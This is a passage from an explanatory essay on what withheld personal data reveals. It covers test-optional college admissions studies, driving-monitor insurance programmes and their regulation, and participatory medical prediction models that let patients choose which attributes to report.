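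Applicants included a score in 44% of applications. The rate was 25% for Black applicants and 57% for Asian applicants. It was 33% for applicants whose parents had no bachelor's degree and 48% for the others. But these groups also had different scores. When McManus and colleagues compared applicants whose scores ranked equally against those of a college's enrolled students, and adjusted for grades and other differences, most of the gaps shrank or disappeared. Applicants with the lowest scores shared them less than half the time, while those at or above the 80th percentile shared them about 90% of the time. Parents' education made almost no difference. The clearest exception was Asian applicants, who shared a median score 65% of the time, compared with over 80% for white applicants. Applicants from poorer neighbourhoods were somewhat more likely to share a low score.

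Applicants also seemed to consider what a college would assume if they withheld their scores. When their scores were at a college's 25th percentile, applicants with mostly B grades shared them about 75% of the time, and those with A or A+ grades only about 35%. This makes sense if they expected the college to impute a missing score from their grades, because a mediocre score is better than a college would expect from a B student and worse than it would expect from an A student. In the researchers' baseline group, the chance of sharing rose by 1.4 percentage points for each percentile point by which a score exceeded the one predicted from the rest of the application.

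Some applicants didn't trust colleges' promises not to hold a missing score against them. Where the pandemic had closed the most schools and test centres, applicants with lowish scores were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to share them. More applicants in those areas had a good excuse for a missing score, but that shouldn't have mattered if they had fully believed the promises. Applicants also responded to the wording on colleges' websites. When a website stressed the value of scores, about half of applicants shared even a score at the 10th percentile. When it played scores down, only about 60% shared a score above the median.

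McManus and colleagues then compared admission rates for sharers and non-sharers with similar scores. For applicants in the lowest quarter of a college's scores, 56% of colleges admitted non-sharers at a rate at least 3 percentage points higher than sharers. In the highest quarter, 58% favoured sharers by at least that much. The researchers conclude that colleges generally kept their promise not to punish non-sharers.

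This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a college that drew a fully adverse inference, treating every non-sharer as an average non-sharer, would also benefit applicants with the worst scores. In the example with scores from 1200 to 1600, an applicant with 1220 gains by withholding the score, whether the college imputes 1400 or 1300. Testing the promise would require comparing non-sharers' admission rate with the rate that their grades and other base features alone would justify, but the comparison here does not adjust for grades or anything else in the application.

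Non-sharers did slightly worse after enrolling. Their first-year grade average was 0.16 points lower on a four-point scale, and 27.8% finished the year with an average below 3.0, compared with 20.6% of sharers. These figures make informative missingness plausible, but they don't establish it, because they don't account for high-school grades either.

### High scores that Dartmouth never saw

In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) examined applications to their own college, Dartmouth, which admitted about 6% of applicants while the test was optional. They found that less advantaged applicants with high scores had a 10.2% chance of admission if they reported their scores and a 2.9% chance if they didn't.

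Their data include about 57,000 applicants from 2021 and 2022, of whom 46%, or about 26,000, asked Dartmouth not to use a score. About 5,000 of those 26,000 had sent Dartmouth a score when they took the test and later changed their minds. The researchers could see these scores, which the admissions officers had not seen. Applicants counted as "less advantaged" if they would be the first in their family to go to college, came from a high school in the most disadvantaged fifth of American high schools, or lived in a neighbourhood with below-median income. The estimate for this group uses 5,748 applicants.

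The researchers could see only some of the withheld scores, so they weighted those to represent all the applicants who withheld. For example, if a 50-point band held 10% of applicants when Dartmouth required the test, and 10,000 people apply now, the method assumes that 1,000 of them have scores in that band. If 600 of them report their scores, the other 400 must be withholding, and if the researchers can see 80 of those 400 scores, each one counts five times. They did this separately for less and more advantaged applicants. The method relies on a strong assumption, that the distribution of scores in each group stayed the same while the total number of applicants grew by 35%. If that is wrong, the estimated number of high scorers who withheld is probably further off than their estimated chance of admission.

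The table gives the percentage of applicants admitted, worked out from the researchers' regressions:

| Applicants | Below 1420, withheld | Below 1420, reported | 1420 or above, withheld | 1420 or above, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 10.2 |
| More advantaged | 1.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| First in family to attend college | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| Not first in family | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 8.3 |

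Among less advantaged applicants who withheld their scores, those with high scores did no better than those with low ones, as one would expect if admissions officers couldn't tell them apart. More advantaged applicants with high scores did better than others in their group even when they withheld their scores, perhaps because officers already knew their schools and could judge their transcripts.

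Sacerdote and colleagues write that applicants multiply their chances of admission by 3.6 when they report a high score. This is a causal claim, but applicants were not randomly assigned to report or withhold their scores. Applicants were more likely to report higher scores, and "1420 or above" is a wide range, so the reporters in it probably had better scores than the non-reporters. A comparison within a narrow band avoids most of this problem. Between 1450 and 1490, the admission rates for less advantaged applicants were 7.4% with a reported score and 2.0% without, which is about the same ratio. For applicants who weren't the first in their family to attend college, the rates in that band were 3.6% and 2.6%, so much of the gap in the table for that group seems to come from differences in scores.

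The headline comparison controls only for whether the score was at least 1420. In an appendix, the researchers also control for recruited athletes and for early decision, in which an applicant commits to one college in advance, and the gap for less advantaged high scorers grows from about 7 percentage points to nearly 9. They don't control for grades, essays or recommendations. In the 50-college study, among applicants with the same score, those with weaker grades were more likely to share it. If Dartmouth's applicants behaved the same way, this omission would make the benefit of reporting look too small. But applicants who sent a score and then withdrew it may have had other weaknesses, or may have differed from the four-fifths of non-sharers whose scores Dartmouth never had.

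Some of the effect is very likely causal. Dartmouth reads scores in context, and when it required the test in 2017 and 2018, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants with scores of 1400 to 1440, compared with 3.8% of more advantaged ones. Admissions officers can't give credit for a score they don't see. The benefit of reporting was also larger for applicants from high schools that sent Dartmouth ten or fewer applications over the four years of data. However, the factor of 3.6 is much less certain than the direction of the effect.

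This could all happen even if Dartmouth kept the promise it made when it went test-optional in 2020, to review applications "without second-guessing the omission or presence of a testing element". A college that keeps this promise can still reject a strong applicant who withholds the best evidence in their favor. Not penalizing a missing score protects applicants whose scores are below what the college would have guessed. Applicants who withhold scores above that guess hurt their chances, usually without knowing what the guess is.

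### Equal behaviour with unequal consequences

McManus and colleagues found that applicants of different backgrounds were about equally strategic. In the Dartmouth study, Sacerdote and colleagues also found that applicants with the same score reported it at similar rates whatever their background. About half of those with scores of 1400 to 1440 did so, for example. The two studies seem to contradict each other because the researchers disagree about what equal rates mean.

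If admissions officers read scores in context, less advantaged applicants should report more often than others with the same score. A score of 1400 is excellent for an applicant from a school where three-quarters of students score below 1200. But that applicant may conclude that 1400 is too low for Dartmouth, where the median score of students who enrol is 1520 and a quarter have scores below 1440. Applicants can easily look up those figures, but not how the admissions office adjusts for their school. McManus and colleagues didn't estimate the benefit of reporting separately for applicants from different backgrounds, so they couldn't have detected this mistake.

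The colleges also differ, so Dartmouth's figures should not be applied to American colleges in general. Dartmouth turns down about 94% of applicants and receives applications from many schools it knows little about. A less selective college, or a state university that gets dozens of applications a year from each local high school, may learn less from a score. The 50-college study also covers only one year, when applicants had little experience with these policies and the pandemic gave all of them a plausible reason for not submitting a score.

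### Who applied and who enrolled

Colleges often say they make test scores optional to attract and admit a wider range of students. In *Test-Optional College Admissions*, Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025) used data from the largest American application platform to see what changed between 2018 and 2021. Underrepresented students didn't apply to elite colleges at higher rates. Elite colleges still received plenty of applications from high scorers, but they enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, especially low-income and first-generation college students. Meanwhile, more high scorers enrolled at less selective colleges.

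Dartmouth's figures are broadly similar. Between 2017–18 and 2021–22, the proportion of less advantaged students fell from 24% to 20% among applicants, partly because more applications came from abroad, but rose from 16% to 18% among those who enrolled. In both sources, at least some of the gains went to applicants with strong records and lower scores, who benefit when colleges draw no adverse inference from a missing score. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the pandemic, which also changed how schools awarded grades and where students wanted to live.

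The findings also suggest that it matters which disadvantaged students a college wants to help. A test-optional policy may help those with good grades and low scores while hurting those with high scores who don't realise they should send them. A college that counts only how many disadvantaged students it enrols will miss this harm.

### Admissions officers and trained models

These studies mostly concern decisions by people. An admissions officer reads essays and letters along with the scores, and probably never calculates an expected SAT score for an applicant who didn't submit one. Nobody can check whether an officer who promised to ignore a missing score did so. The results therefore don't measure how a trained model would treat people who leave a field blank.

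The rule against adverse inference is easy to state for a model but easy to get wrong. A college might fill each blank with the score predicted from the applicant's other features and then train a model on all the records. But Le Morvan and colleagues showed that a flexible model can recognise the filled-in values and learn what a blank predicts. To apply the rule literally, the college could train the model only on applicants who shared their scores and fill in blanks only when it makes a prediction. The model would then learn nothing about non-sharers, and its predictions for them could be wrong if a given score means something different for people who withhold it. Like the lender that rejects non-sharers, the college would also have no outcomes for the applicants it turned down.

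One advantage of a model over an admissions officer is that the college can show applicants the model's guess. Applicants could enter their school, grades and courses on a website and see what score the college would assume if they left the field blank. An applicant with a 1400 who saw that the college would assume 1250 would know to send the score. This would remove much of the harm that Sacerdote and colleagues describe. It would also help applicants who scored just below the guess to withhold their scores, so the college would learn less about those applicants.

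### Colleges that brought the test back

Some colleges have gone back to requiring scores. MIT reinstated its requirement for the 2022–23 admissions cycle, arguing that scores help it identify disadvantaged students whose schools don't offer advanced courses. Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins had followed by 2024. Dessein and colleagues prove that a college with a fixed imputation rule will prefer to require scores if it faces little public pressure or if its views are close enough to the public's. They suggest that Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins moved closer to the public's view of testing after studying their own data. A simpler explanation is that applicants make mistakes about whether to send their scores. Sacerdote said that some students who applied to Dartmouth without a score might have tripled their chances by sending one.

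By contrast, the University of Michigan announced in February 2024 that it would stay test-optional indefinitely, and the University of California stopped considering SAT and ACT scores. In November 2024, Dessein and colleagues reported that most American colleges were still test-optional.

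## Driving monitors in car insurance: discounts for drivers who share data

Car insurers give an immediate discount to drivers who let them record how they drive, and may give a further discount later. Drivers who decline are supposed to pay the ordinary price. By 2017, insurers serving over 60% of the American market offered such a programme. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major one using the insurer's own records. They could see which drivers joined, how many accidents those drivers had with and without the monitor, and what happened to prices for everyone else.

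### How the programme worked

The insurer, which the study doesn't name, offered monitoring only to new customers, who had to decide whether to join before they saw prices for different levels of cover. Those who joined got a discount on their first six months however they drove. The discount averaged 4.6% in the three Midwestern states that Jin and Vasserman examined most closely. Drivers received a small device by post, plugged it into the car and had until the end of the fifth month to record about 100 to 150 days of driving. The device tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and it could beep when the driver did something that counted against them.

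The insurer then reduced the record to a single score and used it to adjust the driver's price at every later renewal. Drivers who finished monitoring got 7% off on average, though a few with bad scores paid more. The insurer announced the average discount and the range in advance but didn't explain how it calculated discounts from driving, and rival insurers never saw the scores.

About 15% of eligible new customers in the three states joined the monitoring program and finished it. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. Jin and Vasserman count the dropouts as non-sharers, so some of the blanks belong to drivers who had seen a forecast of their discount. The dropouts don't seem to have been hiding much, since they made 4% fewer claims than drivers who never joined.

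### Careful driving and careful drivers

The insurer's records cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. While the monitor was in their cars, drivers who shared data made fewer claims than those who didn't. Either the monitor made them drive more carefully, or careful drivers were more likely to join (selection).

Jin and Vasserman could separate the two because monitoring ended after the first period. They compared sharers' claims during and after monitoring, then subtracted the change among non-sharers over the same time. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups alike. The table shows the result for about 756,000 drivers who stayed at least 18 months, before any adjustment for age, type of car and other factors.

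| Liability claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First six months | Average of the next two periods |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sharers | 45 | 44 |
| Sharers | 32 (monitored) | 39 (not monitored) |
| Gap | 13 | 5 |

After monitoring ended, sharers' claims rose by 7 per thousand while non-sharers' fell by 1, so monitoring had been preventing about 8 claims per thousand among sharers. The two groups still differed by 5 per thousand, which suggests that safer drivers were more likely to share their data.

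After adjusting for the factors the insurer uses to set prices, Jin and Vasserman find that monitoring prevented 9 claims per thousand, a 23% reduction from the same drivers' claims without monitoring. Drivers who shared data used the device for an average of 142 days. Scaled up to a full six months, the reduction is 30%, which is the study's main figure.

They attribute 64% of the gap during monitoring to behaviour, which leaves 36% for selection. This split is approximate, because it divides the 9 claims by a gap of 14 that comes from a separate regression on the first period. Among the drivers who stayed 18 months, the adjusted gap was 12, which would put the share due to behaviour at about three-quarters.

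After monitoring, drivers who had not shared data made roughly 3 to 5 more claims per thousand drivers every six months than those who had, with the insurer's other information held fixed. This remaining gap matters most for interpreting a blank. It is informative missingness in real data, whereas Leemann and colleagues had to simulate it.

Some drivers who shared data may have kept their better habits after the device was removed, so part of the remaining gap may also reflect changed behaviour. Jin and Vasserman tested for such learning using drivers' earlier speeding records and couldn't reject the hypothesis that there was none, but this doesn't rule it out. The 30% also applies only to volunteers, and drivers who declined may have been less able to change how they drive. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) also presents evidence that monitoring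 itself changes behaviour, from a year-long randomised experiment with an insurer and a large Asian car rental firm in which drivers drove less harshly when monitored.

The monitoring score was a far better guide to a driver's risk than the decision to join. In the six months after monitoring, the best-scoring fifth of sharers had 60% fewer claims than non-sharers, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. So some drivers volunteered data that made them look riskier than if they had shared nothing.

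### Why most drivers said no

To find out why so few drivers joined, Jin and Vasserman modeled their choices. For each driver in the three states, they knew the prices at this insurer and its five largest rivals, and they could estimate the driver's risk and likely discount. When drivers turn down an offer that looks worth taking, Jin and Vasserman attribute the refusal to a drawback of being monitored.

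That cost averages $93, or 12% of a year's premium, and ranges from $10 to $187. The rewards were smaller for most people. On the average six-month liability premium of $380, the discount for joining is about $17 and a typical renewal discount is about $27. Besides privacy concerns, the $93 includes the effort of driving carefully, the nuisance of the device and any misunderstanding of the offer, and Jin and Vasserman say their data can't separate these.

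Inertia probably matters as well. The average driver passed up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer, and needed a gain of $134 before changing their level of cover. Someone who ignores savings of that size may not have thought much about the monitoring offer.

Risk affects who shares data, partly because riskier drivers dislike being monitored more. Safe drivers therefore have two reasons to join, because they expect a better discount and mind the device less. But about 85% of eligible customers declined or dropped out, so the average non-sharer is close to the average customer. The choice model estimates the lasting difference in risk between sharers and non-sharers at about 21%. If that held among people with the same base features, the formula from the insurance example, α(m₀ − m₁), would make the average non-sharer only about 3% more expensive to insure than the average customer.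 With a full-feature model, an insurer could detect this difference and charge everyone who declined for it.

### Higher profits without a surcharge

Apart from the monitoring discounts, the insurer charged sharers and non-sharers with the same characteristics the same prices, and it didn't raise those prices when it launched the programme. Jin and Vasserman say it avoided an increase mainly to appease state regulators, some of whom dislike any price increase. Non-sharers therefore paid close to what they would have paid under Protected User Consent.

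In the earlier 100-person example, that rule cost the insurer $100,000, but here profits rose. Jin and Vasserman compared the programme with a simulated market without monitoring. Averaged over all drivers, including the many who were never monitored, the yearly changes were:

- $11.60 gained by the driver, or 1.5% of the premium
- $7.90 in extra profit for the insurer, an increase of about 24%
- $6.20 in profit lost by its rivals

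The total gain is $13.30, and most of it comes from safer driving. When Jin and Vasserman removed the change in behaviour from the simulation, the gain fell to $4.80. The 100-person example had no gain from changed behaviour, because sharing a fitness score didn't make anyone healthier.

The insurer also didn't have to offer discounts that fully reflected drivers' scores. A driver who turns out to be 30% safer than expected will often stay for a much smaller discount, since rivals can't see the score. Some of the insurer's profit came at its rivals' expense, as safe drivers moved to the company that could identify them. The simulation assumes that non-sharers' prices stay the same, so it could not have shown that the programme made them worse off.

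### Would the insurer surcharge if it could?

Jin and Vasserman then simulated what would happen if the insurer chose its most profitable prices, including a surcharge for drivers who decline monitoring. In another simulation, they required the insurer to share its monitoring scores with rivals.

| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Scores shared with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge for declining | 0% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
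| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of all drivers in the market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Insurer's profit per driver | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
| Change in consumer welfare per driver | – | +$4.70 | +$2.20 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the surcharge under data sharing is 0.8%.)

The most profitable surcharge for refusing monitoring is small because drivers can switch to a rival. A monopolist could push everyone into monitoring by making refusal expensive enough, since liability insurance is compulsory. Many safe drivers also decline because they dislike monitoring, so the price for those who decline doesn't keep rising. The insurer would do better by raising the discount for joining to almost five times its actual level and earning the money back by making its renewal discounts about 20% less generous.

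If rivals can see the scores, they can offer good drivers a better price at renewal. The insurer then has less reason to pay people to join, and fewer drivers do. Jin and Vasserman conclude that forcing the insurer to share the scores would hurt consumers, but they compare this outcome with the insurer's most profitable prices. Compared with the prices it actually charged, consumers gain $2.20 from sharing. Jin and Vasserman suggest letting an insurer keep the data to itself for a short time, as with a patent, and then requiring it to share. They reach the same conclusion in a later abstract, where they call the sharing rule a data portability policy.

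These simulations assume that no rival has a monitoring programme. That was true in the three states until the second half of 2016, but it describes the market since then poorly. Jin and Vasserman expect data sharing to have similar effects if rivals adopt monitoring, because so few drivers join. But I would put less weight on the 2.7% surcharge, because a driver can't escape a surcharge by switching if every insurer has one.

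### A discount that works like a surcharge

Suppose every driver with certain base features paid $1,000 before a monitoring programme began. The insurer could introduce it in three ways:

| | Advertised offer | Sharer pays | Non-sharer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary price stays at $1,000 | $100 off for sharing | $900 | $1,000 |
| Ordinary price rises to $1,100 | $100 off for sharing | $1,000 | $1,100 |
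| Ordinary price stays at $1,000 | $100 extra for declining | $1,000 | $1,100 |

The first two offers have the same wording, but the second has the same effect as the third. Telling a discount from a surcharge requires comparing the non-sharer's price with what they would have paid without the programme. Last year's price is only a rough guide to that, because premiums also rise when repairs get more expensive.

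The ordinary price can also rise without anyone planning a surcharge. If the insurer updates it each year using only the claims of drivers who still pay it, the price rises as safer drivers leave for monitored prices, as in unraveling. If sharers cost 21% less to insure than non-sharers, the ordinary price rises by about 3% when 15% of drivers share and about 12% when half do. The insurer can truthfully say that it only gives discounts, yet non-sharers pay more because their refusal predicts higher claims. To prevent this, the insurer would have to calculate the ordinary price from everyone's claims, as a base model does.

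### What regulators restrict

Regulators have paid more attention to surcharges for bad driving than to surcharges for declining to be monitored. Canadian Underwriter's *FSCO lays out how insurers should take on usage based insurance programs* (2013) reports that Ontario's regulator wanted monitoring to be voluntary and to begin with discounts only. Meckbach (2021) reports that the discount-only model lasted until November 2020. The current regulator, the FSRA, withdrew the old guidance so that insurers could charge more for risky driving and high mileage, though it must still approve each new programme. Global News found that the programmes it examined after the change still offered only discounts. One gave drivers 10% off for enrolling but could remove the discount if they drove badly, which feels much like a surcharge to someone already paying the lower price.

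Consumer Federation of America's *Auto Insurance* lists Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers among the American insurers that raise premiums for poor monitored driving, while State Farm, Nationwide and others say they don't. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) found that 13% of Maryland policies at 16 insurers with monitoring programmes were enrolled in 2023. Among enrolled policies whose renewal price could change with monitoring, the driving score raised the price for 24% and lowered it for 31%. Many drivers would therefore have paid less by declining monitoring, at least at that renewal.

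With a few exceptions, Maryland law forbids insurers to make monitoring a condition of accepting a driver. This protects access to insurance, but it doesn't by itself stop insurers from charging more to drivers who refuse monitoring. According to the survey, when only some drivers on a policy take part, most insurers give the others a neutral score and average it with the participants' scores. This is imputation, and its fairness depends on how the neutral score is set. If it is the average score of volunteers, who are safer than most drivers, it favours those who declined.

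California avoids the question of surcharges for drivers who decline monitoring by restricting the data insurers can use. According to the California Legislature's *CA AB311*, a bill to change this, California is the only state that still requires insurers to judge a driver's safety record solely from official records of violations and crashes. New York allowed monitoring programmes in 2021 and Idaho in 2022. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) has urged states to protect both drivers who join and those who choose not to. A regulator's review of an insurer's prices is the most direct check on such surcharges among the rules described here.

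### Driving data that nobody chose to share

Insurers can also get driving data from carmakers. Between 2016 and 2024, General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of drivers in a feature called Smart Driver, telling them it would help them drive more safely. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026), GM promised not to give the data to insurers without permission but sold it to data brokers, who resold it to insurers. Some drivers then paid higher premiums.

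In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) of using a misleading enrolment process and of collecting and selling precise location and driving data without drivers' informed consent. The FTC finalised an order in January 2026 that bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The FTC noted that GM drivers can still send their data directly to their own insurer, through an app or a plug-in device, to get a discount.

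On October 29, 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle a case brought by 36 state attorneys general. Smalley (2026) reports in *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* that GM must now get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares their driving and location data. Nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*.

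Data collected in this way also change what a blank means. In a voluntary programme, having a driving record is a mildly good sign, because safer drivers are more likely to join. Having a record that was bought from a broker is not, and lacking one may only mean that the driver owns a different make of car. Drivers who didn't know that insurers could see their data also had no reason to drive more carefully to lower their premiums, so the main source of the gains Jin and Vasserman found would be missing. Both settlements bind GM, not the insurers, so neither limits what an insurer may charge a driver who refuses to share.

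## Participatory systems: optional personal attributes in medical predictions

While drivers who share data with an insurer hope to pay less, patients who tell a hospital their HIV status usually want an accurate diagnosis or prediction. Many clinical models use such personal information. The Denver HIV Risk Score, for example, uses a patient's age, gender, race and sexual practices. Websites often have to explain how they will use personal data and let people refuse to give it, but few clinical models offer an explanation or a choice.

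Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, propose models that do both, which they call participatory systems. Sex, age group or HIV status become optional features, and patients see how much more accurate their prediction is likely to be before they decide whether to answer. The system has to meet two guarantees:

- **Opting out:** in every group of patients, leaving all the optional features blank gives an expected error rate no higher than the base model's.
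- **Reporting more:** each further answer lowers the expected error rate among the patients who could truthfully give it.

(In the conference version, Joren and colleagues require the error rate after opting out to equal the base model's.)

### When personal information makes predictions worse

The second guarantee is needed because extra information doesn't always help, as Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) show in *When Personalization Harms Performance*. They trained two logistic regressions to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea. The base model left out age group and sex, and the full-feature model used both.

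| Patients | Number | Error, base model | Error, full-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Women over 60 and men under 30 got worse predictions because the model used their age and sex. These errors were measured on the training data, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same effect on test data. However, only about three more women and one or two more men got a wrong result.

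One cause is a model that is too simple. A standard logistic regression adds one fixed amount to the score for being female and another for being old, so it can't represent a risk specific to older women. Another cause is that developers choose models by average accuracy. In one of the paper's invented examples, a developer can build the model around either of two features. The first removes 15 errors, all in the larger group, and the second removes 10, all in the smaller group. The developer picks the first, so the smaller group gains nothing from reporting its membership.

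Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the standard method significantly harmed at least one group on four of six clinical datasets. They also studied a model that uses sex and race to predict death among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Including these features significantly harmed Black men and men whose recorded race was neither Black nor white. The second group's error rate would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any other race. Participatory systems don't guarantee that patients can't benefit from misreporting in this way, because their guarantees only compare answering with leaving the field blank.

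### Four groups of patients

Joren and colleagues illustrate their idea with 101 patients. The hospital knows only what these patients choose to report of their sex and age group. A positive outcome means the patient is ill.

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors, base model | Errors, full-feature model | Errors if patients choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Younger women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
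| Older men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Younger men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 | 0 |

The base model can't tell anyone apart, so it predicts the more common outcome, healthy, for everyone and makes 50 errors. The full-feature model gives a younger man the score a, adds w for a woman and adds o for an older patient. It predicts illness when the total is above zero. To classify younger men, younger women and older men correctly, it needs a < 0, a + w > 0 and a + o > 0. An older woman's score is then

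a + w + o = (a + w) + (a + o) − a

All three parts on the right are positive, so the model predicts that every older woman is ill. It has to get at least one group wrong, and older women are the smallest group, so getting that group wrong causes the fewest errors.

If patients can choose, older women leave both questions blank because answering would make their predictions worse, and younger men leave them blank because answering would not improve theirs. Both groups get the base model's prediction, which is correct for them. Younger women and older men answer and also get correct predictions, so no errors remain.

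If the hospital's model had a separate term for each of the four combinations of age group and sex, it would also make no errors, even if every patient had to answer. Here, giving patients a choice lets 51 of the 101 withhold their personal information, but it doesn't keep that information fully private. Anyone who knows the displayed gains can work out that a patient who left the questions blank is probably an older woman or a younger man.

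More simply, a hospital could keep the full-feature model and impute whatever a patient leaves blank. This can break the first guarantee even if the imputed values are right. If the hospital correctly guesses that a patient is an older woman, the full-feature model wrongly predicts that she is ill, while the base model would have been correct. A wrong guess can be worse. If the hospital mistakes a younger man for a younger woman, the full-feature model predicts that he is ill, although both the base model and the full-feature model with his true sex would have predicted that he was healthy.

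### How to build a participatory system

Joren and colleagues describe three designs. In a minimal system, patients either report every optional feature and get the full-feature model's prediction, or report none and get the base model's. In a flat system, they can report any combination of these features at once. In a sequential system, they answer one question at a time and see the gain from the next answer before giving it.

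The algorithm starts from a pool of trained models, which must contain the base model and a full-feature model. By default, the pool also includes a model for each group, trained only on that group's data. The algorithm then takes three steps.

1. **Build the reporting trees.** A tree sets out the order of the questions, and each branch is an answer or a blank. With three yes-or-no features, any of the three can come first, and either of the remaining two can follow each of its three possible responses. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 trees. The algorithm keeps only trees with enough patients on every branch, including at least one with each outcome. Minimal and flat systems have a single fixed tree, so they skip this search.
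2. **Assign models.** At each point in the tree, the algorithm picks the model with the lowest training error among those that need no more information than the patient has given. The base model needs none of the optional features, so it is always available.
3. **Prune.** Working back from the ends of the branches, the algorithm uses separate data to test whether each answer gives better predictions than stopping one question earlier. If there isn't enough evidence of a gain, it removes the question.

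The search is practical for up to about eight optional features. The features must be categories because the system has to estimate a gain for each group. Exact ages or incomes would need a different method.

The sequential design can keep patients from misjudging how much an attribute improves their predictions. In a flat system for intensive-care patients, someone with HIV sees a gain of 3.7 percentage points for reporting only their HIV status, which is an average over HIV-positive patients of all ages. If they are 30 or over, they see a gain of 16.7 points for reporting both HIV status and age group, so they might wrongly conclude that adding their age group gains them 13 points. In the sequential system, patients who have reported HIV see a further gain of 21.5 points for age if they are 30 or over, and no gain if they are younger.

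These figures also show a gap in the second guarantee. If the two systems use the same models, an older HIV-positive patient who reports only their HIV status is about 4.8 points worse off than one who reports nothing (16.7 − 21.5). The guarantee still holds because HIV-positive patients as a whole gain from reporting their status.

### Results on six medical datasets

Joren and colleagues tested the three designs on six datasets. The optional features were age group and sex for sleep apnea and the two cancers; age group, sex and race for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood; and age group and HIV status for general intensive care. The table gives error rates on test data for logistic regression. The base model's error rates were calculated from the reported gains.

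| Task | Patients | Base model | Full-feature model | Minimal | Flat | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.9% | 24.1% | 24.3% |
| Death from cardiogenic shock, eICU records | 1,341 | 21.9% | 21.4% | 21.6% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Death from cardiogenic shock, MIMIC records | 5,289 | 19.3% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Death within five years, colon cancer | 29,211 | 37.1% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
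| Death within five years, lung cancer | 120,641 | 19.5% | 19.6% | 19.5% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Death in intensive care | 7,797 | 21.7% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The full-feature model significantly harmed ten groups in all, including four of the six groups in the lung cancer data. The minimal system harmed none, while the flat and sequential systems each harmed one group, in the MIMIC records, where gains ranged from −1.6 to 9.8 percentage points. So even with pruning, the second guarantee doesn't always hold for new patients.

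The sequential system requested between 58% and 92% of the optional information. On the lung cancer data, the minimal system requested none, because no group gained enough from the full-feature model to justify asking for it.

Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from using several models rather than from letting patients choose. On the sleep apnea data, letting patients opt out reduced the error rate from 29.1% to 28.9%, and using several models reduced it to 24.1%. A hospital could get most of the second reduction by using the same models and requiring everyone to answer.

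The halved error rate on the eICU records is also surprising. When Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a separate model for each group on a dataset of the same 1,341 patients, the error rate was 0.9 points higher than the base model's. They divided the patients only by age and sex and rebalanced the data first, which may explain some of the difference. With eight groups and a fifth of the patients held back for testing, an average group has about 34 test patients, so one wrong prediction changes its error rate by 3 points. The sequential system also had a lower error rate on these records with random forests, at 6.0% compared with 18.6% for the full-feature model.

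Imputation gave mixed results. When the researchers filled in every optional feature from similar patients' records, one version of the full-feature model had an error rate of 29.4% on the general intensive-care data, compared with 21.7% for the base model. On the sleep apnea data, the same method had an error rate of 27.9%, slightly lower than the base model's.

The researchers assumed that everyone would report a feature whenever the displayed gain was positive; no patients actually made this choice. In a separate simulation on the intensive-care data, reporting also carried a burden, such as effort or loss of privacy, and simulated patients answered only if the benefit outweighed it. The sequential system still did better than the minimal one when this burden was high. How real patients would respond to a promise of "4% more accurate" is unknown, and Joren and colleagues leave user studies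 to later work.

### Is the displayed gain real?

A patient can make an informed choice only if the hospital has estimated the gain well, which is difficult for small groups. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that each group should contain more people than there are groups. Nineteen yes-or-no features create 524,288 groups, so data on all eight billion people alive would put only about 15,000 in each. The researchers prove that this isn't enough to verify reliably that every group benefits without further assumptions about the data.

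Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extend this work and give a formula for the smallest usable group. Suppose a hospital has k yes-or-no features and wants to show that every group's error rate falls by at least ε. For any test to have a worst-case chance of error below 25%, each group must contain at least

ln(2ᵏ + 1) / ln(1 + ε²)

people, if the groups are equal in size. With two features, this works out at about 640 people per group for a gain of 5 percentage points, 16,000 for 1 point and 400,000 for 0.2 points.

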